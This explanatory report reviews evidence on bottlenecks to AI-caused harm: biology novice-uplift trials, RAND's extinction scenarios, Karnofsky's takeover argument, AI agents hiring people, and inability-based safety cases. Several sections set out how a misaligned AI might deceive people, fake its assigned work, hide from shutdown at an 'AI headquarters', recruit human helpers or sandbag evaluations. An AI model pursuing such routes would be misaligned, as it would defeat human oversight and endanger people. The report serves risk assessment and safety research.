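Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that an average effect above this range was unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

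The researchers also looked at how far people got. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 monitored steps. For each task, the researchers estimated the probability that AI had a positive effect on progress, however small, and the estimates ranged from 81% to 96%. The result for the 21 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones, so a good start in one task is counted several times.

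AI probably helped a little, but it almost certainly did not turn most novices into competent virologists. The lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect, because nine completions are too few to support that conclusion.

### Four times as accurate on a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave a very different impression. In this study, 57 novices worked on difficult computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading models, and others only the internet.

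Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate by the paper's measure, which compares odds, but their percentage of correct answers rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. On a test of practical virology questions, for instance, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices somewhat.

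AI gave no advantage on one long virology design problem, where people with it scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that contained the key method. They suspect that this let participants read about the method rather than search for it, which removed much of the help AI could have given.

Zhang and colleagues write that models may be lowering the barriers of expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support the claim about expertise well, but tasks that people complete at a keyboard can't establish the claim about tacit knowledge. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect in physical laboratories as an urgent open question. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls this study and Active Site's the most rigorous attempts so far to base the debate on empirical evidence.

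### From good answers to working experiments

Companies could once offer some reassurance by pointing out that their models did worse than experts on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had approached perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests, well above experts' scores. If those scores translated directly into laboratory success, Active Site's AI group should have done far better than it did.

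One likely reason for the gap is that experts write the test questions, stating each problem in technical language and including the facts needed to solve it. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know what went wrong, which details matter or what to ask. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a benchmark in November 2026, adds that older tests use images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

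Participants may also have got less help from the models than the models could give. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although a photograph might have helped with judgements that are hard to put into words.

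Both explanations assume that the models' advice was good and that the novices were the limiting factor. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans questioned this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). Researchers from SecureBio and RAND had reviewed the Active Site participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that the models' advice was often wrong.

They concentrated on one of the core tasks, which began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Only 29 had started the hands-on work with a plan that could have succeeded.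 Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate that the original count implied.

That 41% may overstate novices' laboratory skill, because the people who chose correctly could also have been the more capable ones. Even in that group, 17 of the 29 failed. But a large part of the apparent barrier of laboratory skill was a mistake made before the laboratory work began. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important errors and handle badly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift.

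AI seemed to help most with cell culture, the task that people had expected to depend on tacit knowledge. It did worst in the task that began with a problem on a computer. If tacit knowledge had been the only binding bottleneck, the results should have been closer to the reverse.

### Novices and experts

Some critics of the trial argue that it tested the wrong people. Brent and McKelvey had similarly objected that the usual tests leave out people who already have laboratory skills. Past attackers have often had scientific training, which helps a person ask precise questions and recognise bad advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices. On this view, AI would make experts more dangerous first, so waiting for novices to succeed in a trial would mean recognising the danger too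 late.

The usual reply is that there are vastly more novices. If one person in a million wanted to cause a mass-casualty attack, a country of 300 million people would contain 300 of them, but a group of 200,000 biologists with PhDs would probably contain none. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that willingness is equally common in both groups and ignores how much more likely a trained person is to succeed. Both groups seem worth testing, since either could cause a safety case to fail.

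The evidence about experts comes only from written work. The biologists in OpenAI's 2024 study gained more from AI than the students did, though neither gain was significant. In Anthropic's 2026 test of biologists with PhDs, those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 for their written plans, compared with 0.37 for those without it, and no plan was judged fully workable. It is unknown whether that advantage would carry over to the laboratory, because the laboratory trials described here all used novices.

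Hong and colleagues checked whether prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture, and found no sign that it did. This is weak evidence about experts, because they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice.

### Newer models and more practised users

The models used in the trial are now more than a year old, and UK AISI had already reported stronger effects in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. The institute also said that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. It is hard to tell whether this second finding shows uplift, because many of Active Site's participants succeeded at cell culture without AI.

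Developers' assessments have changed too. The news outlet Forkast reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its assessments of Claude Fable 5 that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. A company has good reason to be cautious here, and its judgement is a different kind of evidence from a count of successful experiments.

Forecasters who knew the Active Site results expected little change. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. They may have overcorrected, since their earlier forecasts were far too high. They also made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure came from bad advice.

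They did think a larger effect would matter. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they raised their estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak caused by people from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate little more than doubled even though the success rate was five times as high with AI, presumably because they thought a novice would face other obstacles to causing an epidemic.

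Another objection is that the participants were not good at using AI. They had four hours of general training beforehand and sent an average of 23 messages a day. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, but that comparison isn't a fair test of the objection, since people who are struggling may ask more questions. It also measures only how much people used the models, and knowing what to ask could matter more. Participants with access became less confident in the models during the eight weeks, while those without access grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

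### Lessons from running the trial

Luca Righetti of METR, who worked on the trial, considers the result very informative, partly because it surprised most experts and partly because it helped establish a baseline for what novices can do in a laboratory without AI, which experts had disagreed about widely. Righetti also accepts much of the criticism. The trial covered only one kind of threat, and its result depended on the participants' skill in using the model as well as on the model's ability, so it may understate what the model could contribute elsewhere. Studies of expert teams working on something new would be more relevant to the worst cases, but harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established procedure against which to judge success.

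Trials like this also take too long to run before each release. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether the quick tests companies use for each release still predict what happens in a laboratory. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

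Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle than people might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop. A null result suggests the danger was lower in mid-2025, but it would be a poor reason to delay building safeguards.

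### When the AI gives the instructions

All of these studies concern misuse. The participants had the goal and decided when to ask for help and whether to follow the advice. No trial tested the situation a misaligned AI would create, in which the AI has its own goal and directs people.

Some of what limited the novices would probably matter less to such an AI. It could ask for a photograph at every stage, and it would not forget to check a doubtful result. Even if it could find only novices, it would not need the average novice to succeed. Nine people completed the core tasks, and an AI that could recruit many helpers could continue with the few who were good at the work.

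In RAND's hacking trials, people with chatbots failed at challenges that newer models, acting on their own, completed within an hour. Biology is different because a person or machine still has to handle the materials. An AI directing a novice would have only the information that the novice or a camera provided, and an unreported mistake could ruin weeks of work. In a minor example from Los Alamos, a model without an accurate picture of the room gave instructions involving a red button that did not exist.

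Directing laboratory work also requires deciding what to do next, and models were still unreliable at this in September 2026. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria reflect what the laboratories decided, so a sensible alternative could have scored badly.

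The agents often showed that they had the necessary knowledge after a one-sentence hint, which suggests that the weakness may not last. OpenAI has already tested whether a model could improve a standard laboratory method, but it chose a method that was simpler than most laboratory work, with well-defined ingredients and an easily measured result.

The Active Site participants also had help that a misaligned AI could not count on. The organisers paid them by the hour and supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded the work of obtaining these resources from the study, and they caution that their results don't show whether the participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project by themselves.

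## Human help and physical infrastructure: RAND's study of extinction scenarios

The Active Site trial provided its novices with a laboratory, materials and wages. A misaligned AI would have to obtain these itself, and it would also rely on power stations and chip factories that people run. RAND, the institute behind the hacking trial, has studied how far these needs would hold an AI back in the most extreme case. Its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether an AI could kill everyone on Earth.

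### Trying to disprove a sceptical hypothesis

Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who led the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team doubted such predictions were much use to policymakers. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out.

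They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working through three threats that people often call existential: nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

This method suits a search for bottlenecks because it starts with physical quantities, such as the number of warheads in the world, that don't depend on how clever the AI is. It could disprove the hypothesis by finding one convincing scenario, but it can't prove the hypothesis, because an AI might succeed in a way the team didn't examine.

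| Threat | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Too few warheads to reach everyone |
| Pathogens | Could not rule extinction out or say whether it was likely | Isolated communities would survive |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear | Production on a huge scale would have to stay hidden |

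The study's conclusion about nuclear weapons is its firmest. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries own, Vermeer's team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are not enough warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and greater intelligence would not give an AI more of them. The current stockpile is therefore close to a true upper bound on the harm an AI could do with nuclear weapons, although that bound would rise if governments built many more.

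The other two threats have no such limit. Vermeer's article calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), is slightly less definite and could neither establish that extinction was likely nor rule it out. In both, the hardest part is reaching communities that would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger.

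The team thinks ordinary climate change would not cause extinction because survivors could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could make it uninhabitable. The team calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The main obstacles are organising the manufacturing and hiding it from governments, and a more capable AI might overcome both.

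### Four requirements

From the three scenarios, RAND's team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. In terms of the bakery example, the four are in series, so an estimator who could show that one was missing would not need to know about the rest.

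The fourth requirement follows from the difficulty of killing the last survivors. A disaster could begin while people were still running the power grid, but an AI would have to keep pursuing isolated groups after most of those people were dead. According to The Sociable's account of the report, the infrastructure AI depends on today "would almost certainly shut down" by then. Human helpers could stand in for robots early in such a plan, but not at the end.

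The second requirement may become easier to meet for reasons unrelated to any AI's plans. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". People would have bought these robots for ordinary work, so an AI that took them over would not need to build its own.

The report also acknowledges that an attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill everyone, and that a small surviving population might die out in the next natural disaster. The obstacles in the table therefore apply to each threat on its own.

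### How demanding a standard extinction is

A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Under the study's extinction standard, then, an AI that killed nearly eight billion people would have failed. The team chose this standard deliberately, and Vermeer describes a nuclear war started by an AI as "cataclysmic". The study's conclusion about nuclear war is no reason to think that an AI with access to nuclear weapons would be safe.

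The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objected that the standard misses how an AI would probably win. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after a bombing raid on Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and without needing to hurry.

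Germany had already invaded the Netherlands with a large army, so the example doesn't explain how an AI would acquire comparable force. A commenter also thought the reply changed the question, since RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow one. That is a fair defense of RAND, but the reply is right that the answer to the narrow question can't be used for the wider one. An AI that sought control would not need to aim for extinction. It also would not have to operate without human maintainers, because they would still be alive.

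The expert review of AI risks published in February 2026 concluded that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that an AI would first have to become much better at carrying out long plans by itself, hiding its actions from its supervisors, reaching systems in the physical world, and stopping anyone from switching it off. These requirements are quite different from RAND's four and do not include running a power grid without people. At least one of these abilities, carrying out long plans, has improved a great deal since February, as the Zero Energy results showed.

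RAND treats loss of control as a separate danger. Its *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control. Without an agreed list, nobody can conclude from a missing capability that the danger is absent.

### Dependence on human labour

Another argument about infrastructure concerns what an AI would have reason to do. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, argues in response that if this happened in a society like today's, the AI would soon die too.

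Power stations would stop without their staff and spare parts. The chips would wear out after about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Much of the knowledge in that chain is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and rival firms have found it hard to copy.

A very capable AI might work out how to do all this for itself. AI Impacts replies that it couldn't be confident without practising, and that people would notice an AI making its own chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice hidden aims. An AI could also try to control the necessary workers until it had learned their skills. But it would need all of them to cooperate, across many countries, which seems much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

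AI Impacts accepts that the argument applies only to an AI that cares about its own future. An AI without long-term goals might destroy itself along with everyone else, but it would also have less reason to seek power. One commenter thought the post overstated the obstacles because its author had not tried to solve them from the AI's point of view.

Even if every step of the argument is right, dependence on people gives an AI a reason only to keep them alive and working, not to leave them in charge. A factory owner who can't do without workers may still control them. The argument is a strong one against extinction in the near future, but it does little to rule out a takeover that leaves the workforce in place.

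### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, made the best-known case that AI systems' lack of bodies would not save humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that AI systems for some reason coordinate to overthrow people, and asks what would happen next. He uses "defeat" literally, to mean that everyone is killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

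Karnofsky thinks AI with roughly human abilities would be enough, whereas many earlier accounts relied on a superintelligence that could invent unheard-of weapons. His reason is that there could be so many copies. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, and assuming that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware.

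Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by imagining a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as ours, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that people would be right to worry. Such a population could pay for help, make deals, and deceive or threaten people.

The obvious defence is to switch off the servers, so Karnofsky's AIs would need at least one place safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies could rent the servers and own the property, so that the site looked like any other business. Or the AIs might stay on a company's machines and fake the work they were supposed to be doing. They could use a fairly modest site to recruit more allies, develop weapons and build robots, until people were as hesitant to attack them as they are to attack many small countries now.

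Karnofsky calls the details speculative, and his calculation covers only the supply of remote workers. The need for physical work could still limit what AI copies could do, however many there were.

Still, his headquarters needs far less physical work than an independent economy would. It could buy electricity and chips through its human owners, relying on outside suppliers as any company does. Suppliers could exploit that dependence only if they knew whom they were supplying and agreed to stop. In Cotra's scenario of agents hidden inside an AI company, the agents don't even need to recruit people, because the company's staff keep supplying the computing power.

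Karnofsky and AI Impacts disagree less than they seem to. AI Impacts thinks an AI could not safely kill everyone at once, and the AIs Karnofsky describes don't begin by trying to. Both assume that an AI could persuade or deceive a small group of people.

### AI agents that hire people

In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened that lets AI agents search for people by skill, location and price, assign them tasks and pay them. The platform reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) later reported the platform's count as more than 776,000. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent able to hire people indirectly gains all of their physical abilities, such as driving a car or carrying an object.

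The best data on what happens there come from Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. They collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. About a third (99) were posted through channels meant for software rather than the website. The share of automated posts could be higher, because a program can also operate a web browser. But a person can use the software channels too, so the figure does not show that autonomous agents posted a third of the tasks.

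Two coders independently looked for tasks that could involve abuse and found six kinds, including fraudulent accounts, impersonation and gathering information about places. The median price across the whole sample was $25 per worker. Mehta and Deshkumar saw clear evidence of people misusing the platform, but only suggestive evidence of agents acting beyond what their users wanted. For example, an account named after a coding assistant had posted parts of its work as tasks, but they couldn't rule out that a person was behind it.

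Willing workers were plentiful. The 303 tasks drew 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per task. Applicants also couldn't tell who was hiring them, since the platform labelled all 99 posts from software channels as coming from a human. People already accept dubious work from other people. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on another site, Freelancer.com, involved some form of abuse.

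There is much less evidence that agents get tasks completed this way. The counts in the paper imply that workers had filled only about 295 of the 12,049 places on offer. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *WIRED*, offered to work for $5 an hour and heard from no agents. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he then applied for tasks. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in a day and also emailed him, which put him off.

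An investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit* disputed whether AI agents were really hiring people on the site, according to the blog of Artificial Studio (2026), a software vendor. JURIST notes that an agent there usually works for a company or developer who connected it.

The site shows that software can reach many people who will do a small job for little money without knowing why. This part of Karnofsky's argument needed the least proof, since people have long taken such jobs from strangers. Because people need little persuasion to take a photograph for pay, such jobs are a weak test of whether an AI could get people to do something they recognised as dangerous, or find someone with the laboratory skill that a biological project would demand.

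Screening might also take little effort. After studying the tasks, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of them, with one mistake. The platform had no such screening at the time. They tested the rules on the same tasks they had used to write them, so the rules would probably do worse on new tasks, especially against an agent that knew the rules.

### How many people AI still needs

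Hiring a few people for errands is very different from replacing everyone whose work keeps AI running. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone for full replacement in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its power supply, mine raw materials, make chips and build the robots to do this work.

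Cotra thinks this might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten. An AI that killed everyone before reaching the milestone would destroy itself too. But she thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed about the timing, and the two of them debated it for the magazine *Asterisk*. In Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee gives a median of 50 years, a chance of less than 10% within 20 years, and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Their main disagreements are about robots:

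- Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots, which manufacturers already make by the thousand, are held back mostly by their software. Better AI would then make existing bodies much more useful.
- Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of sensors, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week isn't worth buying.
- Lee also expects slow growth even after a design works. He had reported on small delivery robots that seemed about to be everywhere, and six years later they were not.

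Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart chip production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the industry's unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn quickly by trial and error. The delivery robots earned thin profits, so they may be a poor guide to an industry where demand far exceeds supply. Lee isn't sure, though, that factory labor is the limit on chip production.

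Both forecasts rest mostly on judgement. Cotra and Lee agree more closely about the present. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute this, though nobody seems to have counted. Cotra would like researchers to map each stage of AI production, record what people still do there and track the number of people needed as it falls.

How far an AI's need for human workers has fallen matters more for a takeover than whether it has reached zero. An AI that needs a million people has to keep much of an economy running. If it needs only a few thousand, Cotra points out, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. She asked about a case in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thought something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people entirely,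 but that it would take tens of millions of workers, because jobs like those at a mine in Chile have to be done on site and are scattered all over the world. He also hoped that people would refuse.

The share of work that machines do is a poor guide to when they will stop depending on people. Lee expects specialised robots to take over 95–99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people. An industry automated to that degree would still stop without its workers. Cotra makes a similar point in a later Planned Obsolescence post. Farm machinery has multiplied harvests, but output would still fall by 100% if everyone stopped working, as it would have in the year 1000. She uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines can first keep operating without people, even if poorly. She expects AI research to reach it first, and chip and power production some time later.

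### The pace of organisational change

Lee's scepticism has much in common with the broader view of AI's effects held by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. In November 2026, their *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced STABL, a research organisation that will study the bottlenecks between what AI can do and what happens in society. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

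Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. People who expect AI to cure most diseases within a few years tend to overlook clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who identify such a bottleneck and stop there, without asking whether anyone could make trials faster. Anyone estimating harm should also ask whether the AI, or someone else, could loosen the limit.

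Their claim is about people and organisations adopting a technology, so it only partly applies to an AI acting against its overseers. An AI that breaks into a computer or hires a stranger online doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. One that works inside an AI company is already in an organisation that adopts AI as fast as it can. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

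The claim carries over better to physical infrastructure. An AI can take over only the robots, factories and power stations that somebody has built and connected, and slow adoption means fewer of them. By Cotra's definition, self-sufficiency depends on both AI's abilities and its use throughout the supply chain. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change in mines and power companies, AI will need people for longer than Cotra expects.

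Kapoor and colleagues also see a capability limit that would apply directly to a misaligned AI. They argue that AI does much better on tasks whose results are easy to check than on open-ended ones, and that the gap is growing. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by leading agents. Taking control of anything large would be an open-ended task. But the limit applies to this year's models, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly because they think the results might change.

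Slow organisations are a problem for defenders too. A power company that takes years to adopt AI may take just as long to secure its control systems against AI attacks. Kapoor and colleagues want society to rely on many defences besides making AI models safe, and they consider resilience the most neglected of them.

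## Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

RAND's team reasoned that an AI lacking any one of four requirements could not cause extinction. AI companies use similar reasoning, called an inability argument, when they decide whether to release a model. They argue that the model is safe because it lacks a capability the harm would require. A developer who can make this argument doesn't have to predict what the model or its users will attempt, because any attempt to cause the harm would fail.

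Companies can make the argument formal by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for an AI model, in which the developer claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer then lists the capabilities that would make the model dangerous and gives evidence that the model falls short of each.

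### A template for hacking

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out such an argument in detail for cyberattacks. Its top claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet measure such risks reliably.

Below the top claim, the developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One branch of the template runs as follows:

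1. **Scenario.** A technical person who is not a security expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity.
2. **Proxy tasks.** Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so the developer chooses tasks to stand in for it. One set of challenges covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. Experiments or expert judgement establish what score would match an apprentice's.
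3. **Evaluation.** Testers try the model on its own, with occasional hints from a person, or as an assistant to people with the right level of skill.
4. **Evidence.** The model scores below the apprentice's level, independent reviewers check the result, and records show that the testers tried hard to get its best performance.

The attacker in this scenario has to both find a weakness and exploit it, so a clear failure on either set of challenges supports the claim, even if the model does everything else well.

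The reasoning has to cover every scenario, though, because ruling out one scenario doesn't rule out the others. To keep the work manageable, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" scenarios, which need the least sophisticated skills. If a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.

That shortcut works only if models find the same things hard as people do, and they often don't. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, did much better at staying hidden than at gathering information. So a model that fails in the scenario a human expert ranked easiest might still succeed in one the expert ranked harder.

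### Gaps in the list of scenarios

For each step, Goemans and colleagues note "defeaters", specific ways the claim could be false. One is that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a company's list of scenarios may have gaps. Asking national security agencies for help would fill some of these gaps.

New kinds of attack are a bigger problem because there is nothing to test. For these, the template replaces the argument for inability with a promise from the developer to watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. This plan might fail if the harm came faster than the response, or if the company was reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. It can't work for a model whose weights are public, since nobody can recall every copy.

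Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about whether the analysis is complete "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases. A developer can always test one more scenario but cannot know how many it has missed.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A proxy task is never exactly as hard as the real one, and it matters whether it is easier or harder. Someone who can't pick a simple padlock almost certainly can't open a bank vault, so failing an easier task is good evidence of inability, though passing it shows little about whether someone could do the harder one. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* quotes one company's test report that uses this logic. The report describes some basic hacking challenges as "effective rule-out evaluations" because a model without those skills was unlikely to attack anything by itself or give an expert much help.

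As models improve and pass the easy tests, developers replace those tests with harder ones. Failing a harder test is weaker evidence that a model is unable to cause harm, because passing it may take more skill than causing the harm would. Gemini 3 Pro couldn't finish a whole attack, for example, but a model with that limit may still help a criminal with parts of one.

The test may also be a different kind of task from the real one. RAND's first hacking trial, for example, tested people with chatbots instead of agents. Goemans and colleagues had already recommended in 2024 that agents be tested separately, because an attacker might build one that did better than a person with a chatbot. They also warned that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly, and that scoring skills separately can miss what a model achieves by combining them.

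### Getting the model's best performance

A test score shows that a model can do at least that well. Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm requires an upper bound on its capabilities, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish one. Better prompts, extra tools or further training might raise the score, and larger computing budgets have repeatedly done so.

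Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep trying such improvements until they stop finding large gains. Even then, a government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws and get more out of it than the developer could. They therefore propose setting the threshold well below the dangerous level. How far below depends on how much a determined attacker could improve the model's performance, which the developer can only estimate.

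The model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and considered it less relevant to misuse. It matters much more for misalignment, because a misaligned AI could have a reason to look harmless. Goemans and colleagues argue that training a model on examples of success should reveal most hidden abilities, but could miss some if the examples are poor or the model would have solved the problem in another way.

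### What developers claimed in 2026

When Goemans and colleagues wrote the template, developers mostly relied on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly. By September 2026, the two leading American companies had stopped relying on them in some of the areas that worried people most.

In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it relied on safeguards to block such help.

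For novel weapons, Anthropic still made an inability argument. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace rare experts, whom it called "the limiting factor" in developing such weapons. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, because the newer model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier one below the threshold. This argument treats expertise as the binding bottleneck, so its strength depends on whether a lack of expertise is what stops people and whether the tests can detect that expertise in a model.

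OpenAI retreated further on hacking. After concluding that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold, it planned a broad release but at first limited the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic said it saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, which is a narrower claim than that the model can't help with an attack.

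Companies that can no longer say a model is incapable of causing harm usually turn to a control argument, which holds that safeguards prevent the model from causing it. Buck Shlegeris, who studies AI evaluations, predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Some still hold, but they tend to concern higher thresholds and require more judgement.

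Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how much an argument that a model is unable to cause harm can depend on judgement. The model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, so those tests no longer helped. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said no, and five said probably or yes. Anthropic then questioned the five again and found that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model. *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line* objects that nobody went back to the eleven. This is a fair criticism, since they could have misunderstood the question too.

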